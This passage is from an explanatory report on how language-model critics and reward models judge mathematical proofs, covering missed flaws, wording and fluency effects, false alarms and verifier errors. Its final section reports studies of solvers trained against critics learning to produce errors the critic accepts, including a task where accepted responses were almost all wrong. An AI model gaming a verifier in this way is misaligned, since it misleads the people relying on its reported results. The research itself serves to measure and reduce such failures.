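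The edits are crude. A lenient judge might treat one wrong number as a typo, and Taşaltı and colleagues didn't check by hand whether each changed number affected later steps. They also didn't test a version with both a mid-solution error and an unrelated wrong answer, so the judges might have overlooked the changed number whatever the answer was.

### Right for the wrong reason

In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) asked ten models to judge flaws that the models had written themselves. In the "right for wrong reason" test, a model answers a question correctly but gives a false explanation. In the prompt's example, the answer to 2 + 2 is 4 "because adding two and two gives five due to carrying the extra unit". The same model then sees the answer and explanation in a fresh prompt and has to say whether the answer is right but the reasoning is incorrect or misleading.

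The scores are adjusted for chance, so 0 means guessing and 1 means perfect agreement with the original instruction:

| What the model had to write | Average score | Unadjusted agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer, right reason | 0.66 | 83% |
| Right answer, wrong reason | 0.58 | 79% |
| Wrong answer, wrong reason | 0.79 | 90% |
| Right answer, incomplete reason | −0.08 | 46% |

(The last column follows from the scores, since guessing a yes-or-no question gives 50%.)

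Models recognised their own bad reasoning more often when the answer was also wrong. They didn't recognise incomplete reasoning at all, which fits the high miss rates for missing prerequisites in PRMBench. Results for right answers with wrong reasons varied a lot between models, from 1.00 for GPT-4o to −0.05 for GPT-5.

A low score doesn't always mean that the model missed a flaw, because it may instead have failed to write a false explanation. The expected reply in all four tests is "yes", so a model that tends to say yes will score too well. Mancoridis and Hitzig also excluded cases where a model refused to write bad reasoning. The test supports the idea that right answers hide bad reasoning, but many of the questions come from medicine and finance, so it provides little evidence of how often this happens in mathematics.

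### Isn't a right answer evidence of sound reasoning?

It is, and a critic that takes it into account isn't making a mistake. The question is how much the evidence is worth. Let s be the share of a solver's solutions with sound reasoning, and r the share of its flawed solutions that reach the right answer anyway. If sound reasoning always gives the right answer, then

P(sound | right answer) = s / (s + (1 − s)r).

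Suppose 60% of the solutions are sound, and flawed reasoning reaches the correct answer, a long number, only 5% of the time. A correct answer then raises the probability of sound reasoning from 60% to 97%, so it is reasonable to accept the solution.

The figures from Guo and colleagues differ considerably. Of their 146 solutions, 58 were sound, and 59 of the 88 flawed ones still had the right answer. So s is 40% and r is 67%, and a right answer raises the probability of sound reasoning only from 40% to 50%. On the International Mathematical Olympiad problems, that probability stays at zero.

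The defence fails when r is high. This happens when the answer is easy to guess, such as a small whole number or "yes", or when the solver is good at reaching answers by spotting patterns. A wrong answer is much stronger evidence than a correct one, since it shows that something went wrong.

Checking the final answer also fails when someone has already selected the solutions for having the right answer. People often ask a critic to find bad reasoning among such solutions. Every answer matches, so the critic has to get its evidence from the steps. Suppose half of these solutions are flawed and a critic accepts 95% of the sound ones. If it also accepts 48% of the flawed ones, as GPT-5 did in Sun and colleagues' test, an accepted solution is sound 66% of the time. If it accepts 17% of the flawed ones, as Claude Fable 5 did, that rises to 85%.

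Even a good bet on the whole solution doesn't help someone who wants to reuse one of its steps. The false rule in the solution above works for 2 and 3 but fails for 4 and 6.

### Theorems already known to be true

A proof has no final answer to compare, but a critic may still know that the theorem is true. If the task is to prove that 6 divides n³ − n, every attempt ends with the same true statement, whether or not the argument is sound. In the formula, r is 100%, so reaching the conclusion is no evidence of sound reasoning.

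A critic could nevertheless check a proof less carefully when it recognises the theorem. This is an inference from the studies of answers, which didn't test proofs, but results from other kinds of judging make it plausible. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026), information that included a wrong earlier verdict lowered a judge's accuracy from 76.3% to 68.5%, although the design doesn't separate the verdict's effect from that of other changes to the prompt. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), which studies judges of AI agents, suggests that a prior belief can lead a judge to stop looking once it finds weak support, and that this would be more likely when the evidence is scattered than when a single test settles the matter. Evidence for a proof is usually scattered over many steps.

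A pair of short proofs could test the idea directly:

- If 2 and 3 divide m, then 6 divides m, because a number divisible by a and by b is divisible by ab.
- If 4 and 6 divide m, then 24 divides m, because a number divisible by a and by b is divisible by ab.

Both proofs use the same invalid argument, so a critic that judges the argument should reject them equally often. If it accepts the first and rejects the second, it is judging the theorem instead.

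## Does confident or formulaic wording sway critics?

Wording sways some critics, but confident words matter less than hedges and fluent reasoning. In a test of five older judges, words like "certainly" did little to help wrong answers pass, while hedges made most of the judges reject more correct answers. A long, fluent chain of reasoning can have a much larger effect. In one experiment, it made Claude Sonnet 4.5 accept five times as many wrong answers.

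An ideal test would keep the mathematics the same and change only the wording. Here are four ways to write the middle step of the shortened proof about n³ − n:

- "6 divides this product."
- "It is well known that 6 divides this product."
- "I think 6 divides this product."
- "Consequently, the product (n − 1)n(n + 1) is divisible by 6."

None of them gives a reason, so a critic that requires one should reject all four. Flawed proofs can only show whether wording hides errors, so the test also needs a sound proof with the same changes of wording to show whether they cause false alarms. None of the studies below runs this full test on mathematical proofs.

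Wording can carry relevant information, though. "I think" may mean that the solver hasn't proved the step, and "it is well known" is a claim the critic can check, so a critic that treats the two differently isn't necessarily making a mistake.

### Certainty words and hedges

*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) comes closest to the ideal design, but it uses factual questions instead of proofs. The researchers had GPT-4o add phrases of certainty ("I am confident that") or doubt ("I'm not sure, but") to existing answers. Human annotators then checked the answers and made the phrases sound natural. Five LLM judges, given a reference answer, had to say whether each answer was correct.

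These are the results of four judges on 1,000 answers by GPT-4, of which 844 were right:

| Judge | Right answers accepted: plain | Certain | Hedged | Wrong answers accepted: plain | Certain | Hedged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 91.2% | 73.7% | 17.9% | 16.7% | 11.4% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 86.5% | 86.5% | 88.5% | 8.3% | 8.6% | 11.5% |
| Llama 3, 70 billion parameters | 94.8% | 94.4% | 91.8% | 32.1% | 26.3% | 23.8% |
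| Llama 3, 8 billion | 95.0% | 90.1% | 47.8% | 53.2% | 38.4% | 12.8% |

Certainty words didn't help wrong answers pass. They made both Llama models stricter and hardly affected the other two. Hedges had a larger effect, especially on the small Llama model, which rejected more than half of the hedged right answers. GPT-4-turbo was an exception and became slightly more lenient.

The drop in GPT-4o's acceptance of right answers also depended on which system wrote them. It was 19.0 points for answers from GPT-4 and 6.6 points for answers from Microsoft's New Bing.

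The researchers also asked judges to choose between a right and a wrong response to an instruction. GPT-4o chose the right one 93.3% of the time when both were plain, and 90.3% of the time when the right one was hedged and the wrong one sounded certain. For the small Llama model, the same change lowered the rate from 77.0% to 52.2%. The rate was even lower, at 46.8%, when the right response was hedged and the wrong one was plain, so sounding certain didn't give the wrong response an advantage over plain wording there either.

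The wording barely affected people's accuracy, which was 87.3% on plain and certain answers and 87.0% on hedged ones, although this part of the study used only 100 questions.

The results may not carry over to proofs. A hedge doesn't change whether a factual answer matches the reference, but in a proof it may mark a real gap. In PRMBench, which uses mathematics, GPT-4o missed confident false statements about as often as other false statements, but the two groups contained different errors.

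### Informal language and typesetting

Changing the style of a correct mathematical answer seems to have little effect on its grade. For *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026) wrote correct answers to 20 mathematics questions, 20 programming tasks and 20 essay prompts. They then rewrote each answer with grammar mistakes, in slang, and with phrasing typical of non-native speakers. One solution to an equation, for example, ended "divide by 2 and boom x = 4". Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5, both with about 70 billion parameters, were told to ignore style and graded every version from 1 to 10.

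In essays, slang lowered scores by 1.90 points with Llama and 1.20 with Qwen. In mathematics, only one of the six combinations of model and style had a statistically significant effect: non-native phrasing lowered scores by 0.40 points with Qwen. Even that may be a coincidence, because if style had no effect, six independent tests at the usual 5% threshold would produce at least one significant result about 26% of the time.

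This is the right kind of comparison for sound solutions, but the mathematics was easy and both models gave most answers nearly full marks, so better wording could raise scores only slightly. Jadhav and colleagues also included no flawed solutions, so their results can't show whether formal language makes critics more likely to miss an error.

QEDBench has many flawed proofs, but its evidence about style is indirect. Gonzalez and colleagues measured how densely each proof used LaTeX, the standard typesetting language for mathematics. Dense LaTeX means many symbols, equations and formatting commands, which can make a proof look rigorous. They then compared this density with the graders' scores:

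| Grader | Correlation between LaTeX density and score |
|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 Max | 0.169 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.157 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | −0.036 (not significant) |

The first two correlations are statistically significant but small. Squaring them shows that LaTeX density accounts for less than 3% of the variation in either grader's scores.

Dense proofs might also have been better, since a solver that writes out its calculations will use more LaTeX than one that skips them. GPT-5.2 Pro's result is some evidence against this explanation. Its scores were closest to the experts', so it should have scored dense proofs higher if they had been better. Correlating density with the experts' own scores would test this more directly, but the analysis doesn't include that comparison.

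Graders might also favour the style of their own model family. Gonzalez and colleagues tested this with a regression that accounted for the experts' scores and each grader's general strictness. The largest effect was for Gemini, which scored Gemini proofs 0.033 higher on the 0-to-1 scale. For GPT, Claude and DeepSeek, the effect was slightly negative.

Style can't explain every undeserved pass. When graders wrote critiques, they often identified a serious flaw and then passed the proof anyway. In those cases, they went wrong when turning the critique into a score.

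### Long, fluent reasoning

Showing a judge the reasoning behind an answer can make it much more likely to accept a wrong one. In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, Tu, Ni and Bi (2026) had models answer 500 questions from each of four collections, two factual and two mathematical. Ten judges said "certain" if they were sure an answer was correct and "uncertain" otherwise. The judges first saw only the question and the answer, then also the reasoning that had produced it. They had no reference answers and wrote no reasoning of their own.

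The table shows how many wrong answers five of the judges accepted on Natural Questions, a collection of factual questions. (The paper gives these figures as shares of all answers, so they are converted here to shares of the wrong ones.)

| Judge | Qwen3-8B's answers alone | With Qwen3-8B's reasoning | DeepSeek-V3.1's answers alone | With DeepSeek-V3.1's reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 77% | 92% | 34% | 98% |
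| Qwen3-8B | 50% | 86% | 23% | 91% |
| GPT-4o | 30% | 29% | 17% | 87% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45% | 23% | 18% | 94% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29% | 8% | 12% | 63% |

Reasoning by Qwen3-8B, a small model, made the two small judges accept more wrong answers but helped two stronger judges, DeepSeek and Claude, reject them, probably because they could detect its mistakes. Reasoning by DeepSeek-V3.1 misled all five judges. They had doubted most of DeepSeek's wrong answers before reading the reasoning, so the reasoning itself changed their judgments. Tu and colleagues suggest that DeepSeek's reasoning looks plausible and well organised even when the answer is wrong.

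The effect was less consistent in mathematics. These are the results for 70 right and 70 wrong answers by Qwen3-8B to competition problems:

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted: answer alone | With reasoning | Right answers rejected: answer alone | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 53% | 84% | 11% | 0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 34% | 87% | 6% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 74% | 70% | 20% | 3% |
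| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 83% | 87% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 1% | 9% | 7% | 11% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70% | 54% | 3% | 21% |

The Qwen judges accepted nearly everything once they saw the reasoning. Claude became stricter with right and wrong answers alike, so its lower miss rate came with more false alarms. GPT-4o's 1% is surprisingly low for a judge that couldn't write out any working, and it reflects a single answer.

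With reasoning, the Qwen3-8B judge accepted 87% of the wrong answers on GSM8K, up from 40% without it. Its agreement with the correct verdicts still rose from 75.2% to 94.6%, because 94% of the answers were right and it accepted 99% of all answers.

The reasoning in this experiment adds arguments as well as fluent prose, so a judge that accepts a wrong answer may have found the argument convincing, whatever its style. Tu and colleagues tried to separate the two by inserting four true but irrelevant sentences into Qwen3-8B's reasoning, such as one about how long the Earth takes to orbit the Sun. When these came at the start, the share of answers accepted fell from 91.0% to 61.0% for the Qwen3-8B judge, from 48.6% to 18.4% for GPT-4o and from 24.4% to 1.0% for DeepSeek. When they came at the end, GPT-4o still accepted 39.2%.

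The researchers conclude that fluency helps answers pass. That is plausible, but a sudden remark about the Earth's orbit also gives critics a reason to doubt that the writer was thinking about the question. Rewriting the same argument in clumsy prose would have been a cleaner test of fluency. The figures also combine right and wrong answers, so some of the lost acceptances were correct answers wrongly rejected.

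### How critics can ignore style and still be fooled by it

At first sight, the evidence conflicts. Slang barely changed the grades of correct mathematics, and *Reward Under Attack* (2025) found that rewording correct solutions barely moves some PRMs, yet fluent text with serious flaws can still score well. Both can be true of the same critic. Suppose a PRM gives these scores to four versions of a proof, all in readable prose:

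| | Plain wording | Formal wording |
|---|---|---|
| Sound proof | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Flawed proof | 0.84 | 0.85 |

Changing the wording moves the PRM's score by only 0.01, so the PRM would look robust in a test that rewords sound proofs. But the flaw lowers the score by only 0.06, and the PRM accepts all four versions at a threshold of 0.5. If it scored a garbled proof at 0.20, it would distinguish readable text from unreadable text much better than it distinguishes sound arguments from flawed ones.

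To reveal this problem, a test has to change the mathematics while keeping the style the same. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) did something similar with single statements, using a model to turn true theorems from recent research papers into plausible false ones. One theorem says that a graph has a certain property exactly when every vertex has even degree and the graph has an odd number of matchings (sets of edges with no shared endpoints). The false version replaces "matchings" with "perfect matchings", which cover every vertex. It reads just as well, but a cycle of four vertices disproves it.

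Three models had to say whether 56 such theorems and their false versions were true:

| Model | Right about true statements | Right about false statements |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 81.3% | 60.7% |
| GLM 5.1 | 63.4% | 49.1% |
| Step 3.5 Flash | 52.7% | 41.1% |

All three models did worse on the false statements, which suggests that they tend to accept anything worded like a theorem. Step 3.5 Flash was right less than half the time overall, which is worse than random guessing. However, these are difficult research claims presented without proofs, and a critic that can read an argument has more information to use.

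### Judges released in 2026

The hedging study used judges from 2024 or earlier, so it is weak evidence about current critics. The LaTeX effect appeared in two graders from 2025 but not in GPT-5.2 Pro. Claude Sonnet 4.5, also from 2025, is the newest judge known to be misled by long reasoning, and it might have done better if it had been able to reason before giving its verdict.

There is some evidence about newer judges from the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad. To reduce the influence of style, Dekoninck and colleagues had Gemini 3.1 Pro rewrite every model's proofs in the same formal style without changing the mathematics. Three models then graded the rewritten proofs with a marking scheme, and people reviewed the grades:

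| Proofs by | Score after human review | GPT-5.4's score | Claude Opus 4.6's score | Gemini 3.1 Pro's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 95.2% | 95.8% | 95.8% | 95.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74.4% | 74.4% | 80.4% | 85.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47.0% | 47.0% | 58.9% | 66.1% |

Claude and Gemini were still too generous, especially with the weakest set of proofs. Style differences between solvers can't explain this, because the rewriting had removed most of them. The rewriting may even have made flawed proofs look more rigorous, but nobody graded the originals for comparison, so the effect of the new style is unknown.

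GPT-5.4's near-perfect agreement with the final scores probably overstates its accuracy slightly, because the reviewers could read the judges' explanations. For the two geometry problems, the reviewers also assumed that the judges had collectively found every error.

The wording of the marking scheme mattered more than expected. Small phrasing problems often misled the judges and caused much of their disagreement with people.

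The newest models seem less likely to accept false theorems, at least when asked to prove them. Dekoninck and colleagues asked GPT-6.1 Sol to prove 53 false statements, with two attempts at each, and it claimed a proof in only 2 of the 106 attempts. On the corresponding true statements, it claimed a full proof in 70 of 106 attempts and wrongly rejected the statement in 2. The two false claims and two wrong rejections all concerned the same question, and each relied on a theorem published in 1996 that a new paper had just shown to be false.

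## When do critics reject valid steps?

Critics most often reject valid work because they treat a harmless omission or choice of convention as an error. Even rare false alarms add up over a long proof. Suppose a critic wrongly flags each valid step with probability f, independently of the others. The chance that it flags at least one step in a valid proof of k steps is

1 − (1 − f)ᵏ.

| Valid steps wrongly flagged | 10-step proof | 30-step proof | 100-step proof |
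|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 3% | 10% |
| 0.5% | 5% | 14% | 39% |
| 2% | 18% | 45% | 87% |
| 5% | 40% | 79% | 99% |

To keep the last column below 5%, the critic could flag at most about one valid step in 2,000. But false alarms probably aren't independent. A critic that wrongly rejects a certain notation may flag twenty steps in one proof and none in the next, so the share of proofs with a false alarm would be lower than in the table.

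False alarms also lead to missed errors. Suppose a 100-step proof has one wrong step, which the critic flags 80% of the time. At a false-alarm rate of 2%, it also flags about two of the valid steps, so roughly seven in ten of its flags are false. Someone who checks the flags and keeps finding valid steps may start to ignore them or make the critic less sensitive. A less sensitive critic might have a false-alarm rate of only 0.1% but miss 50% of errors instead of 20%.

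### Four causes

Each of these objections to a proof about n³ − n is mistaken:

| Cause | Valid step | Objection |
|---|---|---|
| Demanding detail that experts omit | n − 1 and n are consecutive, so one of them is even | The solver hasn't proved that odd and even numbers alternate |
| Not knowing a convention | When n = 1, n³ − n = 0, which is divisible by 6 | 0 isn't a multiple of 6 |
| Distrusting an unfamiliar method | For n ≥ 2, (n − 1)n(n + 1)/6 is the number of ways to choose 3 objects from n + 1, so it is a whole number | The solver never considers the remainder when n is divided by 3 |
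| Inventing a problem | n³ − n = (n − 1)n(n + 1) | When n = 2, the left side is 4 |

One more line extends the counting argument to the other integers, because n³ − n is 0 when n is 0 or 1, and changing the sign of n only changes the sign of n³ − n.

### Missing detail and conventions

GPT-5.5-xhigh wrongly rejected 95 valid proofs in AdvancedMathBench. Kong and colleagues classify 94 of these rejections as over-strict, meaning that the critic rejected the proof for a conventional omission, an equivalent boundary convention or a harmless flaw in presentation. In one case, the solver used a standard linear approximation in a stability argument, and the critic rejected the proof because it omitted the routine derivation.

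Intern-S2 wrongly rejected only 17 proofs, 12 of them because it was too strict. It rejected the other five because their interpretation differed from its own, although the two were equivalent. In one example of this type, a proof used closed intervals to build the Borel σ-algebra, the standard collection of sets that probability theory measures. Intern-S2 rejected the proof for not using open intervals, although both give the same collection.

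These categories overlap because GPT-5.5 also objected to equivalent formulations and notation. The 94 therefore include some objections to unfamiliar conventions as well as demands for more detail, and the paper doesn't count the two separately.

The experts were supposed to record even small omitted justifications as recoverable errors, and a proof counted as valid only if they recorded no errors. So when GPT-5.5 flagged missing details in a valid proof, the experts had either considered those details unnecessary or overlooked their absence.

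The prompt's instruction to "judge conservatively" when a step was plausible but under-justified may have made GPT-5.5 stricter, but Claude Opus 4.8 had the same prompt and rejected far fewer valid proofs. On the 31 doctoral-level problems, GPT-5.5 accepted 53% of valid proofs, down from 79% overall, while Claude still accepted 96%. Advanced proofs often leave out more routine work, which could explain GPT-5.5's drop, but the doctoral-level sample has only 91 proofs, including the flawed ones.

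Two QEDBench graders may have marked complex analysis proofs harshly for a similar reason, since experts in that field accept routine steps that the models penalised. However, a low average mark can also come from giving flawed proofs too few points, so we can't tell from it how many valid proofs the graders rejected. Harsh marking was also the exception, and in abstract fields Gonzalez and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.5 scored proofs up to 0.18 higher than the experts did.

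### Exploratory reasoning

There is less evidence that critics reject valid steps because the method is unfamiliar. GPT-4o and Qwen's 72-billion-parameter PRM both scored over 99 on PRMBench's correct alternative solutions, so they flagged few valid steps as errors there. Those solutions are tidy, however, whereas reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 try an approach, express doubt about it and start again. Most PRMs were trained on text that looks quite different from this.

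Yang, He and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the First Error*, measured false alarms on this kind of reasoning directly. They collected 800 long solutions to competition problems and labelled the steps with OpenAI's o1 and human annotators. The rates below follow from the precision and recall they report:

| PRM | Valid steps rejected | Share of accepted steps that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork's PRM, 7 billion parameters | 64.9% | 6.4% |
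| Math-Shepherd's PRM, 7 billion | 62.4% | 13.7% |
| PRM trained by Yang and colleagues on long reasoning | 19.4% | 15.0% |
| PRM trained on PRM800K | 3.7% | 36.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 2.8% | 36.6% |
| PRM trained on Math-Shepherd's data | 0.6% | 38.7% |

The first two PRMs reject too many valid steps. Their training data can't fully explain this, because another PRM trained on Math-Shepherd's data rejected less than 1% of valid steps. The underlying model or the threshold for accepting a step may matter more.

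Yang and colleagues also compared error-free solutions with ones in which the solver made a mistake and later corrected it. Math-Shepherd's PRM accepted 79% of the error-free solutions but only 27% of the self-corrected ones. The 21% of error-free solutions it rejected are false alarms. Its rejections of self-corrected solutions are harder to classify, because those solutions contain real errors that a critic following the first-error convention should flag.

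*Out of Distribution, Out of Luck* (Dontsov, Korznikov and colleagues, 2026) tested whether Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B could guide solvers. At each step, the solver wrote five candidates and kept the one with the highest score. Four ordinary mathematical models improved on all three benchmarks. Mathstral, for example, rose from 40% to 55% on MATH500. The three reasoning models got worse in eight of nine comparisons, usually by a few points or less. In the ninth, a small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 rose from 24% to 42% on OlympiadBench.

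The researchers think the PRM judges reasoning models' text partly by its formatting. They found 50 internal features that responded more strongly to this text than to ordinary solutions, and 40 of them responded to things like spacing, punctuation and special characters. But they selected features that distinguished the two kinds of text, so many were likely to track formatting. They also didn't switch off any of the features to see whether the PRM's scores changed.

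This experiment shows that the PRM's scores were unreliable, but not whether it rejected valid steps. Nobody labelled the steps, so the PRM may have scored valid steps too low or flawed steps too high. The table above suggests the second, because the same PRM rejected less than 3% of valid steps in long reasoning, while more than a third of the steps it accepted were wrong. *Is PRM Necessary?* (2025) reports that existing PRMs were little or no help in choosing among answers from DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, and often did worse than majority voting, but it leaves the same question open.

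### Reordering and padding a solution

Steps 2 and 3 of the original proof about n³ − n don't depend on each other, so swapping them shouldn't change a critic's verdict. *EST-PRM* (Shihab, Afrin and colleagues, 2026) tested five PRMs on changes of this kind, which reordered independent steps, padded solutions with restatements, or added words such as "clearly". It started with 5,000 solutions, half of them deliberately corrupted, and kept 4,687.

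The table shows how much two of the changes weakened the correlation between a PRM's scores and correct final answers, and how often they raised a score by more than 10%. It omits the fifth PRM, whose scores barely correlated with correctness before the changes.

| PRM | Original correlation | Drop: padding | Drop: reordering | Scores raised: padding | Scores raised: reordering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
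| Math-Shepherd | 0.38 | 0.13 | 0.15 | 22% | 33% |
| Skywork | 0.41 | 0.05 | 0.12 | 12% | 30% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 0.43 | 0.09 | 0.04 | 48% | 22% |
| DeepSeek-Math | 0.40 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 39% | 15% |

Confident wording had the smallest effect and never lowered the correlation by more than 0.02.

Padding can move a score in either direction if the PRM averages its step scores. Suppose a solution has k steps with an average score of r, and the solver adds m restatements with an average score of r′. The overall average then changes by

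m / (k + m) × (r′ − r).

If a critic judges a solution by its average step score, adding four restatements that score 0.9 to four steps that score 0.6 raises the average to 0.75. If the restatements score 0.4, the average falls to 0.5, which could make the critic reject a sound solution.

EST-PRM doesn't show how often critics reject valid steps. Padding lowered Math-Shepherd's average score by 0.027, but that figure combines sound and flawed solutions. In Shihab and colleagues' plot of Math-Shepherd's scores, reordering raised the scores of flawed solutions and left those of sound ones roughly unchanged. That shift would cause the critic to miss errors more than it would cause it to reject valid steps.

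Some changes in score may also have been justified, because reordering sometimes damaged the reasoning. Annotators found such damage in 11.3% of a sample of 500 modified solutions. The team removed the damaged solutions it found, but others may remain.

### CriticGPT and the cost of catching more errors

When OpenAI researchers developed CriticGPT in 2024, they found that critiques listing more problems included more real bugs in code but also more invented ones. They could adjust this balance with a setting in their search procedure. People working with CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and reported fewer invented ones.

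Most critics today are general reasoning models, and how strict they are depends on their training and instructions. Kong and colleagues classified 94 of GPT-5.5's 95 wrongful rejections as over-strict, so invented problems seem to be a minor cause. However, they had no separate category for invented problems, so some of the 94 could involve them.

The trade-off itself hasn't gone away. Kong and colleagues trained Intern-S2 as a proof grader and tested it at each stage on 94 proofs that it hadn't seen in training:

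| Training | Valid proofs accepted | Flawed proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.1% | 51.6% |
| Reward for correct verdicts | 65.5% | 67.3% |
| Reward for correct verdicts and reasons | 66.1% | 72.1% |
| Same, with more expert-labelled proofs, mostly flawed | 56.8% | 79.8% |
| Same, with about 1,200 more valid proofs | 81.4% | 77.0% |

By the fourth row, the grader caught far more errors than at the start but also rejected more valid proofs. Adding valid proofs to its training data raised its acceptance rate for valid proofs by 25 points and lowered its rejection rate for flawed ones by only 3. Much of its strictness therefore seems to have come from having too few valid proofs to train on. The test set had only 94 proofs, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

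Kong and colleagues made the extra valid proofs by having models repair flawed ones using the experts' corrections. Strong models, including GPT-5.5, then had to approve the repairs. This filter would tend to remove the terse but valid proofs that GPT-5.5 wrongly rejects, which are the examples the grader most needed.

### Asking how serious a defect is

A critic that looks for any defect will nearly always find one, because published proofs leave out routine steps. *SnapJudge* (Huang, Pruthi and Dhingra, 2026), a paper on detecting AI-written mathematics, instead asked GPT-5.6 Sol how much work it would take to correct a proof. This tested whether the model could judge proofs.

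The model had to list every imperfection, however small, and quote the text at fault. It then scored only the worst one from 0 to 10 and placed the proof at one of four levels, each with its own requirement:

| Level of repair | What the critic must provide |
|---|---|
| None needed | A list showing that it found only cosmetic problems |
| One line | The missing step or condition, written out |
| Substantial | The new argument needed, and why a short repair fails |
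| Impossible | A counterexample to the theorem itself |

These requirements make it harder for a critic to report a serious problem that doesn't exist. In the n³ − n example, a critic that rejects the factorisation at n = 2 would have to produce an integer n for which 6 doesn't divide n³ − n before it could call the proof unfixable, and no such integer exists.

Huang and colleagues tested the method on 17 proofs from withdrawn conference submissions in which reviewers had pointed out a flaw, and on 13 proofs that reviewers had described as correct. GPT-5.6 Sol gave 12 of the 17 flawed proofs a score of 5 or more, which means that the proof needs a substantial new argument or worse. It gave scores in the same range to 2 of the 13 proofs described as correct.

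The 13 control proofs had a median score of 4, meaning a real gap that a careful reader can repair in one line. At least seven therefore scored 4 or more, and a critic that rejected every proof with such a gap would have rejected those seven instead of two.

These counts are too small to establish an error rate. The false-alarm rate could plausibly be from about 2% to 45%, and the miss rate from about 10% to 56%. The reviewers may also have been wrong about some proofs. Huang and colleagues didn't ask the model for a plain verdict on the same proofs, so it's unclear from this test how much the severity scale helped.

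### Who decides what is too strict?

An objection that is right for a student's proof can be wrong for a research paper, and researchers write different standards into their prompts. *QED-Nano* (2026) trains a small model to prove theorems, and its grader must deduct marks for "any skipped steps or vague statements". When SnapJudge's judge compared human and AI proofs from research papers, it was instructed not to penalise brevity or "omitted routine verifications". The first judge could therefore fail a terse proof that the second passes, without either making a mistake.

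Petrov and colleagues tell the judge in its prompt that the solver was instructed not to skip steps or call them trivial, so the judge has a reason to penalise omissions. AdvancedMathBench gives a similar instruction to models that write proofs, but doesn't mention it in its prompt for critics. If the solvers that wrote the 888 test proofs were given that instruction, some of GPT-5.5's 94 objections would be fair under it, even though the experts accepted the omissions.

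An objection that sounds fussy may also point to a real weakness. Ospanov and colleagues had GPT-5 mini grade an olympiad solution whose human mark was 1 out of 7, 16 times without a reference solution or marking scheme and 16 times with both. Without them, the average mark was 2.9, and one response described a chain of inequalities as "asserted without clear derivation". With them, the model described the same step as "clear and valid" and gave full marks every time.

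Whoever sets the task should therefore tell the critic who the proof is for and which results the solver may assume.

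## What happens when a solver is trained against a critic?

A solver trained against a critic learns to write whatever the critic accepts, which can include the errors the critic tends to miss. Part of the problem arises without any training. Suppose 80% of a solver's errors are of type A, which the critic catches 95% of the time, and 20% are of type B, which it catches only 40% of the time. Out of 1,000 errors:

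| Type | Errors made | Caught | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 800 | 760 | 40 |
| B | 200 | 80 | 120 |

Type B makes up 20% of all the errors but 75% of the accepted ones. In general, the odds that an accepted error is of type B are

odds before checking × (miss rate for B / miss rate for A).

Here the odds start at 1 to 4 and the miss rates are 60% and 5%, so the odds rise twelvefold to 3 to 1. The critic is still useful because it removes 840 of the 1,000 errors, but most of the errors left in accepted solutions are the kind it misses most often.

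### How training strengthens the effect

Selecting solutions that the critic accepts only filters what the solver already writes. Reinforcement learning uses the critic's verdict as a reward, which makes the solver more likely to repeat whatever the critic accepts. For example, if the critic accepts "this product is clearly divisible by 6", the solver gets no extra reward for showing that the product is divisible by both 2 and 3.

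Training doesn't always make things worse. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) works out when it does for an automatic checker that never changes and accepts every correct response. Such a checker gives correct responses and accepted errors the same reward. The accepted errors increase more easily if they already make up a large share of what the checker accepts, because training reinforces them in proportion to that share. They also increase if the traits that separate correct responses from rejected ones are even stronger in the accepted errors. A tidy layout could be one such trait.

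In the simplest case, the solver can give a correct response, an error that the critic accepts, or a response that the critic rejects, and each has its own adjustable weight. Under the paper's condition, accepted errors then become more likely relative to correct responses exactly when more than half of the accepted responses are errors. A solver that rarely finds a sound proof is therefore most at risk, because nearly everything the critic accepts from it is wrong.

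Moya and colleagues saw a similar pattern in simulations. When errors initially made up 10% of accepted responses, correctness improved. At 30% it improved and then declined, and at 50% it declined from the start.

They also trained a small language model to replace digits in a sequence according to given rules. The checker looked only at the last two digits, and each prompt included a hint that was correct only in those two digits. After training, the checker accepted 99.4% of responses to new problems, but only 2.2% were correct. The researchers designed the task to be exploitable, so the result shows that the mechanism works in a language model, but not how often it occurs in practice.

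The training records can't show whether the critic has accepted incorrect responses, because the rewards and responses would look the same if every accepted response were correct. Finding out requires outside information, such as expert checks of some of the accepted proofs.

### High scores and almost no right answers

Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, studied this with PRMs from two families, Skywork and Qwen. They began by editing solutions from ProcessBench and measuring how the scores changed. These are the average changes for the 7-billion-parameter PRMs, on a scale from 0 to 1:

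| Edit | Qwen PRM | Skywork PRM |
|---|---|---|
| Solution reworded | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Solution made wordier | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Numbers in the question changed | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| False assumption added to a step | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Question replaced with an unrelated one | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Question removed | −0.07 | −0.20 |

A good critic should ignore a change of wording, but the Skywork PRM's scores also changed little when false assumptions were added. In one example, a sentence assuming that a and b are both greater than 20 was added to a solution about remainders. The Qwen PRM gave some of these solutions a score near 0 and barely marked down others, so its average doesn't describe either group well.

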